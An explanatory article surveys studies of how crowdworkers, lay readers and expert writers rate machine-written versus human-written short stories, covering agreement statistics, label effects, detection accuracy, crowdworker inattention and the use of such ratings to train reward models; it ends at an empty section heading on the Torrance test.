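# Crowdworker and expert-writer ratings of machine-generated fiction

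## Who rates machine-written fiction, and what the ratings are for

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a short story in seconds, but it is harder to establish whether the story is good. Researchers have mostly asked people to rate both machine-written and human-written stories. The companies that build the models also collect ratings, which they use in training.

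Experiments have produced conflicting results. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT (Infobae, *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos*, 2026). Readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked ten creative writing experts to apply fourteen yes-or-no tests to 48 stories, twelve from *The New Yorker* and the rest by language models. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30% for stories by Claude 1.3, the best of the three models, and 9% for ChatGPT's.

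*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) compares six studies of this kind. In two of them, ordinary readers rated the machine's writing above the human writers' work, and in two others, literary experts rated it below. In the remaining two, one with writing students as raters and one with a language model, the ratings were about equal.

### Crowdworkers, lay readers and experts

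A crowdworker is a person who does small paid tasks through an online platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. A lay reader is a rater without professional training in writing or literature. In this research, the two groups are mostly the same people. For example, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 516 college-educated general readers through Prolific for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. But a person can belong to one group without belonging to the other. When the fantasy author Mark Lawrence asked visitors to his blog to rate eight very short stories, 964 people voted, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. They were blog readers rather than hired raters. Similarly, a professional novelist who takes tasks on Prolific is a crowdworker but not a lay reader.

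Better pay and attention checks may improve crowdworkers' ratings if the problem is their working conditions, such as a fee per task that rewards speed. But if lay readers simply like different things than experts do, more checking won't make their ratings match.

An expert reader has professional training or standing in fiction. To design their fourteen tests, Chakrabarty and colleagues admitted only people with a formal education in creative writing, such as a Master of Fine Arts (MFA, the usual US graduate degree), authors with a traditional publisher, or university teachers of fiction. They found these people through a freelancing website and paid them $70 for an hour-long survey. Other studies used different criteria. The 2025 experiment used 28 writers from leading US writing programmes. An earlier study by Marco and others, which compared GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron, used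 six editors, scholars and instructors. Marco and colleagues concede that the line between expert and non-expert is approximate and varies between datasets.

The argument for consulting experts comes from the Consensual Assessment Technique, a method in creativity research which holds that the most valid measure of a work's creativity is the collective judgement of experts in its field. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) calls the method reliable but labour-intensive. The method also takes it as given that experts' judgement is the one that counts, which some people would dispute. Experts have a good claim to know what is original in a short story, but a much weaker claim to know what the public will enjoy.

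### Three ways of asking

Most of these studies use one of three tasks. In one, raters score one text at a time on a Likert scale, a numbered scale that often runs from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. For example, a worker might give a story 4 out of 5 for coherence and 2 for originality. Four of the five datasets that Marco and colleagues analysed use this method. The scores are cheap to collect but hard to compare across raters, because one rater may give a 4 to a story that another would give a 3, even if they think equally well of it.

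A pairwise comparison avoids that problem because the rater only has to pick the better of two texts, such as two openings to a story about a flooded village. The choice doesn't show how good either text is, though, since the winner may be excellent or just less dull than the other.

A rater using a yes-or-no rubric answers a fixed list of questions about a single text. For example, an editor reading a story about two sisters selling their mother's house might be asked, "Does the ending grow out of what went before?" She answers no and explains that the story ends without resolving the sisters' quarrel. *Art or Artifice?* uses fourteen tests of this kind, adapted from an older test of creative thinking by the psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance, with a short written reason for every answer. The rubric also affects what the rater pays attention to, since the editor has to consider the ending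 even if she would otherwise have been thinking about the dialogue.

Whatever the task, a rater's answer can depend on who she believes wrote the text, so blind evaluations don't tell her whether the author was a person or a machine. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that people rate creative writing lower once they learn that AI had a part in it, and that experimenters had little success in reducing this aversion. According to the abstract of their preprint, *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg instead told half of their readers that a human had written the story and the other half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. Readers gave higher marks when they believed the author was human. They nevertheless gave higher marks to the stories the machine had actually written, which a prejudice in favour of machines cannot explain.

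When several people rate the same text, researchers want to know how far they agree. Raw agreement misleads here, since two people tossing coins will agree half the time. The usual remedy is a statistic called kappa, which expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two raters give the same verdict on 70 stories out of 100, and chance alone would produce 50 matches, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* averaged 0.41 over the fourteen tests, which Chakrabarty and colleagues call moderate agreement.

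### From ratings to a trained model

Preference data are records of which of two texts a rater preferred. Pairwise comparisons produce them directly, and other ratings need some arithmetic first. Marco and colleagues added up all the marks a reader had given a story or, for yes-or-no tests, counted the yeses. They then placed that total, S, between the lowest and highest totals the same reader had given to any story:

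ρ = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

For a reader whose totals run from 10 to 30, a story with 25 points gets 0.75. Any two stories with different values form a pair with a winner, and ties are dropped. This procedure makes ratings from strict and generous readers comparable. It also loses information, because an inventive story with little coherence can get the same value as a coherent story with little invention.

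One use of preference data is to compare models. On the site Chatbot Arena, users submit prompts and choose between the models' answers. The site's creative-writing ranking combines those choices into one score per model, as *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) describes.

Engineers also use the ratings to train story-writing models. They first train a second model, the reward model, on the recorded choices until it can predict which of two texts raters would prefer. The story-writing model then produces new stories, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the story-writing model towards whatever scores well. No person needs to read the new stories. If the original raters liked long sentences and tidy endings, the reward model will tend to score such stories higher, and the story-writing model will produce more of them. Marco and colleagues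 cite a 2024 study by Lu and others, which found that training on human preferences lowered models' scores on an index of linguistic originality by about 30%. The index is based on how much of a text one could piece together from snippets of the web, so it measures fresh wording rather than merit.

Fiction depends on human ratings more than some other subjects do. A program can check the answers to many mathematical problems, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works. No equivalent check exists for the quality of a short story, and the nearest substitute is another language model acting as judge. When Chakrabarty and colleagues had three 2023 models apply the fourteen tests, the models' answers showed almost no correlation with the experts'. *CreativityPrism* (2025) used a model as judge, but only for those of the fourteen questions on which experts had agreed at least moderately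 and the model had passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human annotator. Both studies used human ratings as the standard for deciding whether to trust a model's. A weak judge is also hard to spot from its output alone. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) includes a competence check for every model judge, because a model that cannot do the task will still produce probabilities.

Feedback on a novel comes too slowly to use in training. Reviews and sales figures arrive months after publication, which may come years after the writing began, and it takes longer still to find out whether people go on reading the book. Hired raters are also slow with work of this length. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers collected 10,920 judgements, and each pair of excerpts ran to at most 900 words, which takes under four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Reading a pair of 100,000-word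 novels at that speed would take over 13 hours.

Quick ratings of short passages stand in for the reception of books. Lawrence's stories ran to about 350 words, and those in *Art or Artifice?* averaged 1,400. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their 450-word limit by arguing that an excerpt isolates the voice, style and quality that a writer must sustain over any longer work. They add that the models of the time could not keep a plot coherent over many thousands of words. The first argument is sound within limits, but a writer can have a fine voice for 450 words and still be unable to develop a character over ten chapters. A rater who sees only the excerpt can't detect that weakness, so her choice can't train a reward model to detect it either.

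### What could produce opposite verdicts

The studies differ in too many ways for a simple comparison of results to explain why they conflict. In Marco and colleagues' table, for instance, the literary experts always judged machines against professional writers. The conflict could have at least five separate causes.

One possible explanation for the general readers' ratings is carelessness. In the 2025 experiment, when the models worked from prompts alone, agreement on writing quality (measured by kappa) was 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. Random clicking could produce agreement that low, but so could attentive readers with very different tastes, which is how Chakrabarty and colleagues interpret it. Random clicking would also pull the result towards an even split, whereas the general readers leaned towards the machine's text. They may still have been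 inattentive in a less random way, such as by choosing whichever text was easiest to read.

Experts and lay judges may want different things from a story. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compares how the two groups judged human and machine writing under the same conditions. When the models worked only from prompts, lay judges preferred the human writing in 44.0% of comparisons and experts preferred it in 82.7%. Differences in the texts or the task cannot easily explain such a large gap.

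The rubrics also differ. Sears and Weisberg asked how absorbing and how good a story was. The experts in 2023 answered fourteen specific questions, and a reader could thoroughly enjoy a story while admitting that it fails most of them.

The results may also depend on which human writing the machine's is compared with. A machine story that loses to one from *The New Yorker* may well beat one by an average writer, as happened in one of the six studies. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in another of the six, by Porter and Machery, lay readers preferred machine-written poems to those of canonical poets, including Shakespeare.

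Finally, the studies tested different models. Those that failed the fourteen tests date from 2023, and *Fabula* (2026), a paper on building a storytelling assistant with working writers, notes that newer models appear to write better fiction. But newer and larger models don't always get better ratings. Across four of the datasets that Marco and colleagues examined, the highest preference rate for a machine was 57.59%, for a small model called BART-large, when business students compared its film synopses with those of average writers. GPT-4, a far stronger model, got 13.12% from critics who compared its synopses with Pron's. Training may matter more than age or size. In the 2025 experiment, MFA-trained readers strongly preferred human passages to those of models working from instructions and sample texts. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of the author it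 was imitating, MFA-trained readers preferred its passages to the human ones.

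## Whether lay readers can recognise machine stories, and how they rate them

Ordinary readers had trouble recognising machine-written stories even before ChatGPT existed. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave people without special training stories, news articles and recipes, and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. The machine-written texts came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI introduced in 2019 and 2020. The evaluators did somewhat better than chance with GPT-2, but with GPT-3 they were right only about half the time, which is about what guessing would achieve.

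Clark and colleagues then tried three quick ways of training evaluators: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and pairs of human and machine texts. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, and the improvement was not consistent across stories, news and recipes. The evaluators' reasons often contradicted each other. If one reader takes a clumsy sentence as a sign of a machine and another takes it as a sign of a person, one is right whenever the other is wrong, so the group can score 50% even though both read closely. Careless crowdworkers would also score 50%, so researchers can't tell the two cases apart from accuracy alone. Clark and colleagues treated their result mainly as a warning about untrained evaluators, whose judgements researchers commonly used as the gold standard for machine-written text.

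### Three experiments with ChatGPT stories

Sears and Weisberg's *Bot or not* returns to the question using ChatGPT and only fiction. According to The Indian Express, the researchers ran three experiments with 2,587 people in the United States. They took human-written stories from established literary journals and used ChatGPT 4.0 to generate a similar story for each. Each story took about five minutes to read. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026) that the first experiment collected ratings from 1,682 people aged 18 to 81, and the other two tested recognition with 424 and 481 people. These figures add up to the total, but the preprint counted only 1,498 people in the first experiment.

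The researchers measured how far a story absorbed its readers with the Story World Absorption Scale, a questionnaire on mental and emotional involvement, according to a Ukrainian news report, Інше ТВ's *Не такі вже й помиї* (2026). As already mentioned, ChatGPT's stories led by 6% for quality and 8% for engagement.

Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how widely the ratings varied. Suppose the human stories averaged 5.0 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.2. A 6% lead would put the machine stories at 5.3, a quarter of a standard deviation higher. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of a machine story would then give a higher mark than a randomly chosen reader of a human story about 57% of the time. That is a real advantage, but the human story would still get the higher mark in about 43% of such comparisons,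 so "readers prefer machine stories" describes the average rating better than it describes any individual reader.

### The effect of the label

Because Sears and Weisberg assigned the labels regardless of the true author, their readers fell into four groups. Two subtractions separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label:

text effect = average mark for ChatGPT's stories − average mark for human stories, with both labels included in each average

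label effect = average mark under the "human" label − average mark under the "ChatGPT" label, with both kinds of story included in each average

Il Foglio reports that labelling ChatGPT's stories as human-written raised their ratings by about 3%. If the label had the same effect on human stories and the two effects add up, the quality ratings would look roughly like this, with the lowest group set at 100. These numbers are illustrative and calculated from the reported percentages; they are not the study's averages.

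| True author | Readers told "ChatGPT" | Readers told "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 100 | 103 |
| ChatGPT | 106 | 109 |

The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to machine stories that readers believed a person had written. In a bookshop with honest labels, the machine story would still lead, by 106 to 103, but that lead is only about half as large as when the labels play no part.

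Even that smaller lead depends on the label effect being small. The University of Michigan reports that disclosing AI authorship lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, about twice the effect that Il Foglio gives. The figure comes from sixteen experiments with a total of 27,491 participants, according to PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. A penalty of that size would cancel ChatGPT's 6% lead for quality if the two figures were directly comparable, but the two research teams used different texts and questions. Still, whether readers prefer machine stories may well depend on whether they are told which stories those are.

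As the previous section noted, the researchers found little that reduced the aversion. In the first five of the sixteen experiments, they tested whether the content of the writing changed people's reaction to the label. One of these, described in the *Online Appendix*, had 1,440 participants and compared first-person with third-person writing. Readers might mind a machine more when it writes "I", since it has no life of its own to describe.

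In Messingschlager and Appel's (2022) first experiment, with 325 people, readers were less immersed in a piece of contemporary fiction when they believed that an AI had created it. A second experiment, with 489 people, replicated this result for contemporary fiction but showed no such difference for science fiction, perhaps because a machine seems a more fitting author for a story about machines. A single figure for "the AI penalty" therefore hides differences between genres.

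Commentators disagree about whether the label effect is a mistake. Il Foglio calls the idea that a story is worth more because of the life and hard work behind it an aesthetic prejudice. Gautam Mehra, the founder of an AI research firm, disagrees in The Indian Express, arguing that people value a passage partly as evidence that someone thought and felt something and decided to express it, so its history is part of its value. Whether the effect is a mistake depends on what the researchers asked. A reader who reports being less absorbed by a story about a dying father, once she believes that no one lived through it, may be describing her experience accurately. A lower mark for the quality of the prose is harder to defend, because the words are the same under either label, and judging the words alone requires blind ratings.

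### Worse than guessing

In the second and third experiments, participants read one human-written story and one machine-written story and had to identify the human-written one. In one experiment, 39.4% got it right, according to The Indian Express, and in the other, which the researchers ran months later, 52% did. *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* gives the lower figure as 39.93%. The difference doesn't affect the interpretation, but only 39.4% corresponds to a whole number of correct answers from 424 people (167).

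If 424 people all guessed blindly, between about 45% and 55% of their answers would be correct in 95 out of 100 such experiments. The later result, 52%, is well within the equivalent range for 481 people. The result of 39.4% is far below 45%, so careless answers can't explain it. These readers were responding to a real difference between the stories but attributing it to the wrong author. If they had all reversed their answers, they would have scored about 61%.

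The ratings suggest how this could happen. The Indian Express reports that participants who relied on the language or their own enjoyment tended to guess wrong. Someone who expects people to write better stories but enjoys the machine's story more will conclude that a person wrote it. If every participant had reasoned this way, the share of correct answers would have equalled the share who preferred the human story.

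"People cannot tell the difference" describes the later experiment better than the earlier one, in which readers had a wrong idea of what machine prose looks like. Perhaps they expected it to be stiff or confused, whereas ChatGPT's stories were fluent. Such a misconception is easier to correct than an inability to see any difference. The rise from 39.4% to 52% is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of participants, and more people had come across AI writing by the time of the later experiment. Exposure may have weakened the misconception without yet giving readers an accurate idea of machine prose. But the researchers did not assign people to more or less exposure, so other differences between the two groups could also explain the change.

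### Three pairs of stories

The experiments involved many readers but very few texts. Adding readers gives a more precise estimate of how people respond to these six stories, but does little to show how they would respond to other stories. If readers on the whole liked machine and human stories equally well, so that either story was equally likely to win in any given pair, the machine's story would still win all three pairs one time in eight, however many readers took part.

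The same problem affects the recognition score. If readers guessed at random on two pairs, and a third was so misleading that only 18% got it right, the average would be about 39%. The low score would then come from one unusual pair, not from a general misconception about machine prose. A study with fifty pairs and far fewer readers per pair would make it easier to tell which explanation is right.

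Other evidence suggests that the choice of texts matters. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes a study by Haoran Chu, a professor of public relations there, in which ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as those by human authors. Chu concluded that AI was good at consistency and logic but "still weaker at writing engaging stories than people are". Engagement is close to what Sears and Weisberg measured as absorption, but they found the opposite. In both studies, people rated a story lower when they thought an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. Several studies using different texts have now found this label effect, so it is better supported than the lay preference for machine fiction.

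Mark Lawrence's blog quiz adds eight texts, four by AI and four by well-known or award-winning authors. According to PC Gamer, his readers could not reliably tell the AI stories from the human ones and preferred the AI's. This supports Sears and Weisberg's findings with a different genre and different human writers. However, Lawrence asked people to rate each story and guess its author in the same quiz, so readers might have rated a story lower because they suspected AI wrote it, or suspected AI because they had rated it low. Sears and Weisberg avoided this problem by collecting ratings and guesses in separate experiments.

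ChatGPT 4.0 was also an old model by the time the paper came out in 2026, so the results don't establish how readers would respond to later models. Readers may like those models' stories even more, or may have learned to spot their habits. The experiments support only the claim that American adults rated a few short pieces by ChatGPT somewhat higher than a few published literary stories and could not identify which were which. *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* notes that the experiments did not compare literary skill, originality or the ability to sustain a long work.

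### Who recognises machine writing

According to the abstract of *Bot or not*, participants who reported more expertise with AI were more likely to guess correctly, but those with more expertise in fiction were not. Інше ТВ reports that people who knew the technology well could pick out patterns typical of AI, such as its use of dashes and certain sentence constructions. Il Foglio quotes Weisberg as saying that people who claimed a literary background were less accurate. This is compatible with the abstract, which rules out only a positive correlation between fiction expertise and accuracy.

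Readers who love novels know a lot about what makes a story good, but that doesn't teach them ChatGPT's habits, such as how often it uses dashes. They may even be at a disadvantage if they expect a machine to write badly and are given a competent story. However, these readers' knowledge of fiction was self-reported, and most of them were probably not experts.

Professional work with language doesn't guarantee success either. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 69 translators three anonymous short stories in Italian, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by a human author, and asked how likely it was that an AI had written each. On average the results were inconclusive, but a statistically significant 16.2% of the translators, or about eleven people, distinguished the machine's stories from the human one. A group whose average is near chance can therefore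 include a few people who know what to look for. With only three stories to judge, it is hard to tell which of the eleven have a dependable skill and which were lucky. Testing the same people on more stories would help.

The best evidence that people can learn to recognise machine text comes from non-fiction. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired annotators to read 300 English articles, decide whether a person or a machine had written each, and explain the decision in a paragraph. The machine articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Annotators who often used language models for writing were very good at this, even without training or feedback. The majority verdict of five of them was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. They outperformed most automatic detectors in the study, even when the researchers had paraphrased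 machine text or altered it to seem more human.

A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters when they tend to be right, and less accurate when they share a misconception. If five people are each right 93% of the time and make their errors independently, at least three of them will be wrong together about once in 325 articles. Among five readers who are each right 39.4% of the time, as in Sears and Weisberg's earlier experiment, the majority would be right only about 31% of the time.

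The near-perfect score may not hold for short stories. Articles may contain more of the stock phrases that give a model away, and a fiction writer can use a strange word or an abrupt transition on purpose. But some readers struggle with non-fiction too. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human writing from the output of any of six language models. The contrast with Russell and colleagues' results suggests that experience with language models matters a great deal, although their annotators also read many more texts and had to justify each answer. Sears and Weisberg's correlation suggests the same for fiction. None of these studies had frequent users judge 300 short stories, which would show how far their skill extends.

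### Recognising a text and judging its quality

Readers who can't tell machine stories from human ones may still like one kind better, so their failure to tell them apart doesn't show that machines write as well as people. Suppose a reader has two stories about brothers repairing their late father's boat. She finds one moving and the other dull, but has no idea which is ChatGPT's. She can form that preference just by reading both stories, without the accurate idea of how machines write that she would need to identify the author.

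In Sears and Weisberg's study, lay readers failed to recognise ChatGPT's stories but rated them higher on average than the others. If the two sets had been equal in everything readers cared about, their average ratings should have been about equal too. The failed guesses alone could not have shown that lay readers found ChatGPT's stories at least as good, so the researchers needed the ratings.

Successful recognition also has little to do with quality. Russell and colleagues found that their annotators relied heavily on particular words, along with more complex features of the text. A word that a model overuses can reveal that it wrote an otherwise excellent article. A badly plotted machine story may pass as human because many people plot badly, but an editor who mistakes it for human work can still see that the ending doesn't work.

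## How paid crowd rating works and where it fails

Much of the detailed evidence about paid crowd rating dates from 2021 to 2023, when researchers were testing GPT-2 and similar models. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences, but its stories soon drifted from their prompts and often made little sense. Careful readers should therefore have rated them below human stories, and if a group of raters did not, the rating was probably at fault. These studies provide little evidence of how well machines write now, but they are still useful for understanding the raters, because researchers continue to hire people through the same platforms.

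### One rating task from start to finish

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) presents HANNA, a set of 1,056 rated stories. The stories are based on 96 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write stories on request. In one prompt, an exterminator dies and has to fight every insect and animal he ever killed. Each prompt has one human-written story and ten machine-written ones, each from a different system.

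Chhun and colleagues hired raters on Mechanical Turk, admitting only workers in five English-speaking countries who held Amazon's Masters qualification, a status for workers with good records. In each task, a worker read one story, with the human story for the same prompt beside it for comparison. The worker rated the first story from 1 to 5 for relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The researchers expected each task to take 90 to 120 seconds and paid $0.28 for it, or roughly $8 to $11 an hour. To catch people who hadn't read the story, they asked for the name of the first character mentioned and rejected answers that took less than 30 seconds.

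Three workers rated each story, and the researchers averaged their marks. The human-written story about the exterminator got 5, 2 and 4 for coherence, an average of 3.7. That average doesn't show whether the workers understood the story differently or one of them barely read it.

Averaging helps when raters make independent errors, since these partly cancel out. Chhun and colleagues estimated the reliability of their three-worker averages on a scale where 1 would mean that the averages reflected only differences between stories. The estimates ran from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity. A standard formula, known as Spearman–Brown, predicts how reliability rises with the number of raters:

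Rₙ = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one worker's marks, and Rₙ is the reliability of the average mark from n workers. For surprise, a reliability of 0.28 with three workers implies an r of about 0.11, so reaching 0.8 would take about 31 workers per story. For complexity, ten workers would be enough. As with majority votes, adding workers would not remove a bias they all share.

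Unlike Sears and Weisberg's rating experiment, HANNA has many stories but relies largely on three workers, who gave more than 78% of its 19,008 ratings.

The human stories averaged 3.76 across the six criteria, compared with 2.73 for the best system, a version of GPT-2, and 1.86 for the worst. Researchers kept using these ratings after the models were obsolete. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of the field, lists HANNA as one of the two most cited datasets of its kind. Marco and colleagues used HANNA to model readers' preferences. *EvolvR* (2025) trained an automatic judge on HANNA's ratings and used it as the reward model for a story-writing system.

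### Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers

Chhun and colleagues showed workers a human story for comparison because of an earlier experiment. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared Mechanical Turk workers with three English teachers. Both groups rated 200 human stories and 200 by GPT-2, written for the same prompts and cut to at most 150 words. They scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance and likability. Three workers rated each story, and each worker earned $0.20 per story.

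Karpinska and colleagues call the teachers experts. The teachers were qualified to teach English as a second language and were used to marking students' writing. But that qualification is not training in fiction, so they were closer to experienced lay readers than to editors or novelists.

Karpinska and colleagues first tested filters on workers who saw only human-written stories. The strictest combination required an approval rate (the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted) above 90%, at least 1,000 approved tasks and residence in an English-speaking country. It raised the average coherence rating from 3.92 without filters to 4.11, but hardly changed the ratings for grammar or relevance. Clients rarely reject work, and the researchers cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of at least 98%, so a 90% threshold excludes very few people. Country made more difference,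 as workers from countries where English is not the main language averaged only 3.45 for coherence even though they met the other two requirements.

Even with all three filters, the results changed from day to day. The researchers ran the same task on three days with different workers, and the human stories averaged 3.37, 3.73 and 3.42 for likability. A separate group gave GPT-2's stories 3.42. A team that ran the task only once could therefore have found the human stories slightly behind, clearly ahead or exactly level, depending on the day.

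The difference was clearer when workers rated the human and GPT-2 stories for a prompt together. The table shows the average rating for human stories minus the average for GPT-2 stories, calculated from Karpinska and colleagues' results.

| Criterion | Workers, one story at a time (range over three days) | Workers, both stories together | Teachers, one story at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
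| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Karpinska and colleagues attribute the change to calibration, the standard a rater has in mind when she gives a mark. A worker who sees one incoherent story after another may give a 4 to the least confused of them. When she sees a human story beside it, she can tell how much worse it is.

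The teachers rated GPT-2's stories a week after the human ones, without being told that a machine had written them, and still gave them lower marks for everything except grammar. In interviews, they said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most workers rated only one or two. Hiring the teachers cost $187.50 per 200 stories, about 30% more than the $144 for workers.

### How long the workers spent reading

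Amazon's record of working time is misleading because some workers accept several tasks at once and do them one after another. Karpinska and colleagues therefore measured the time between one submission and the next. By Amazon's count, one worker took an average of 360 seconds per story, but the corrected average was 22 seconds and the median 13. Just reading 150 words takes 36 seconds at 250 words a minute, yet about 42% of the ratings came from workers with a median time below 40 seconds. The teachers averaged 70 seconds for a human story and 87 for a GPT-2 story. The GPT-2 stories took longer partly because the teachers were trying to work out what the author had meant.

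Paying per story rewards this haste. At $0.20 a story, someone who takes 13 seconds per story earns at a rate of about $55 an hour, while someone who takes 70 seconds earns about $10. Doubling the fee would double both rates, so workers would still earn more by rushing. Higher pay is more likely to help if workers are paid for their time, though Karpinska and colleagues did not test this.

Removing the fast workers from the second day's results raised the human stories' average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. The average likability rating barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.67.

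Because of such problems, Chiang and Lee (2023) avoided Mechanical Turk in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* and hired three certified English teachers through a freelancing website, paying each $140 per 200 stories. The teachers rated human stories above GPT-2's on all four attributes: grammar (3.76 to 3.56), cohesiveness (4.29 to 3.19), likability (3.78 to 2.59) and relevance (3.35 to 2.38).

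These teachers had read all of GPT-2's stories before any of the human ones, so their standards might have shifted. Chiang and Lee then had three other teachers rate the stories in mixed order. Grammar scores were now almost equal, at 3.89 and 3.88, and the gap in likability fell from 1.19 points to 0.57. Human stories still scored clearly higher on everything but grammar. The reading order may have exaggerated the first result, or the second group may have had different tastes.

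### Raters who use a chatbot

Chiang and Lee mainly wanted to know whether a language model could replace the human raters. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, both rated the human-written stories higher than the machine-generated ones, as the teachers had. The text-davinci-003 ratings cost less than $5, compared with $140 for one teacher to rate 200 stories. Crowdworkers can also save effort by pasting a story into a chatbot and submitting its ratings for pay.

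Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, looked for this kind of shortcut in a writing task. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 for each summary of a medical abstract. Their detector, trained on ChatGPT's summaries and on human ones from before ChatGPT's release, flagged between 15 and 21 of the 46 new summaries, depending on the confidence threshold. They therefore estimated that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and even the lower figure has a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 45%. Keystroke records gave the detector some support, since it classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

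A follow-up study on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated language model use at about a third among 168 workers. In a second experiment with 720 people, the researchers asked some workers not to use language models and showed them the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy and paste. Estimated use was 15.9% in this group, compared with 27.6% among workers with no restrictions.

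These estimates may not hold for story ratings. Choosing a number takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters have less to gain from a chatbot unless they also have to explain each rating in writing. The figures date from mid-2023, and Veselovsky and colleagues expected them to change as models became more popular and capable.

If raters do use chatbots, the usual checks could easily miss it. A chatbot can name the first character in a story, and a worker can wait before submitting an answer. Agreement between raters might even improve. When Chiang and Lee asked text-davinci-003 three times how likable each human story was, its answers had a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.49, compared with 0.08 for the three teachers. Researchers could mistake the higher figure for a sign of careful reading. The ratings would also reflect the chatbot's preferences.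 ChatGPT tended to give violent or impolite stories low marks for likability, and a reward model trained on such marks could learn to penalise a good crime story.

### Inattention and taste

Answers to check questions, like reading times, are evidence of inattention. *COMPASS* (2022) cites a 2019 experiment by Ippolito and colleagues, who included one check question among eleven in a story task and found that workers' answers to it were close to random guessing. To screen out inattentive workers, *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) hired only Masters workers, paid $2 per story task and discarded responses that failed an attention check.

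Some findings could reflect either inattention or taste. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites Clark and colleagues' finding that Mechanical Turk evaluators tended to judge a text by its form rather than its content. A rater in a hurry can notice clumsy grammar without following the plot, but a careful rater may also care more about style than plot.

A rough calculation helps to estimate how much of the difference between workers and teachers in 2021 was due to inattention. Suppose that a share q of the workers' ratings had nothing to do with the story, and that the other workers judged as the teachers did. The careless ratings would add the same amount to both averages, so:

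workers' gap = (1 − q) × teachers' gap

If all the ratings from fast workers were worthless, q is 0.42 and the expected gaps are 0.38 for coherence, 0.74 for relevance and 0.42 for likability. The gaps were slightly larger than this when workers saw both stories together, so inattention could account for all of those workers' remaining difference from the teachers. The gaps were much smaller when workers saw one story at a time. Inattention could explain those only if far more than 42% of the ratings were worthless, so poor calibration probably contributed too. The calculation is approximate, because a fast rating isn't necessarily worthless and the share of fast ratings varied from 20% to 72% between experiments.

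Differences in taste should be easiest to see in the likability ratings. The teachers read carefully, yet they agreed on likability no more than chance would predict, for both the human and the GPT-2 stories. On average, they still preferred the human stories, as did the workers who saw both kinds together. There is no sign that workers as a group preferred GPT-2's writing.

Paying raters for their time and removing those who rush can reduce inattention, and showing two stories together gives raters a common standard. But some lay readers prefer newer models' text to human writing even when they read attentively. If researchers kept tightening their filters until the remaining raters agreed with experts, they would be excluding people for their taste.

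## The Torrance-inspired test of creative writing

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked experts to evaluate stories using the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW), a set of fourteen yes-or-no questions whose structure comes from a 1960s psychological test. They used these questions instead of general ratings such as likability. They chose experts over crowdworkers partly because Mechanical Turk workers had struggled to tell GPT-2's stories from human ones.

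### Torrance's original test

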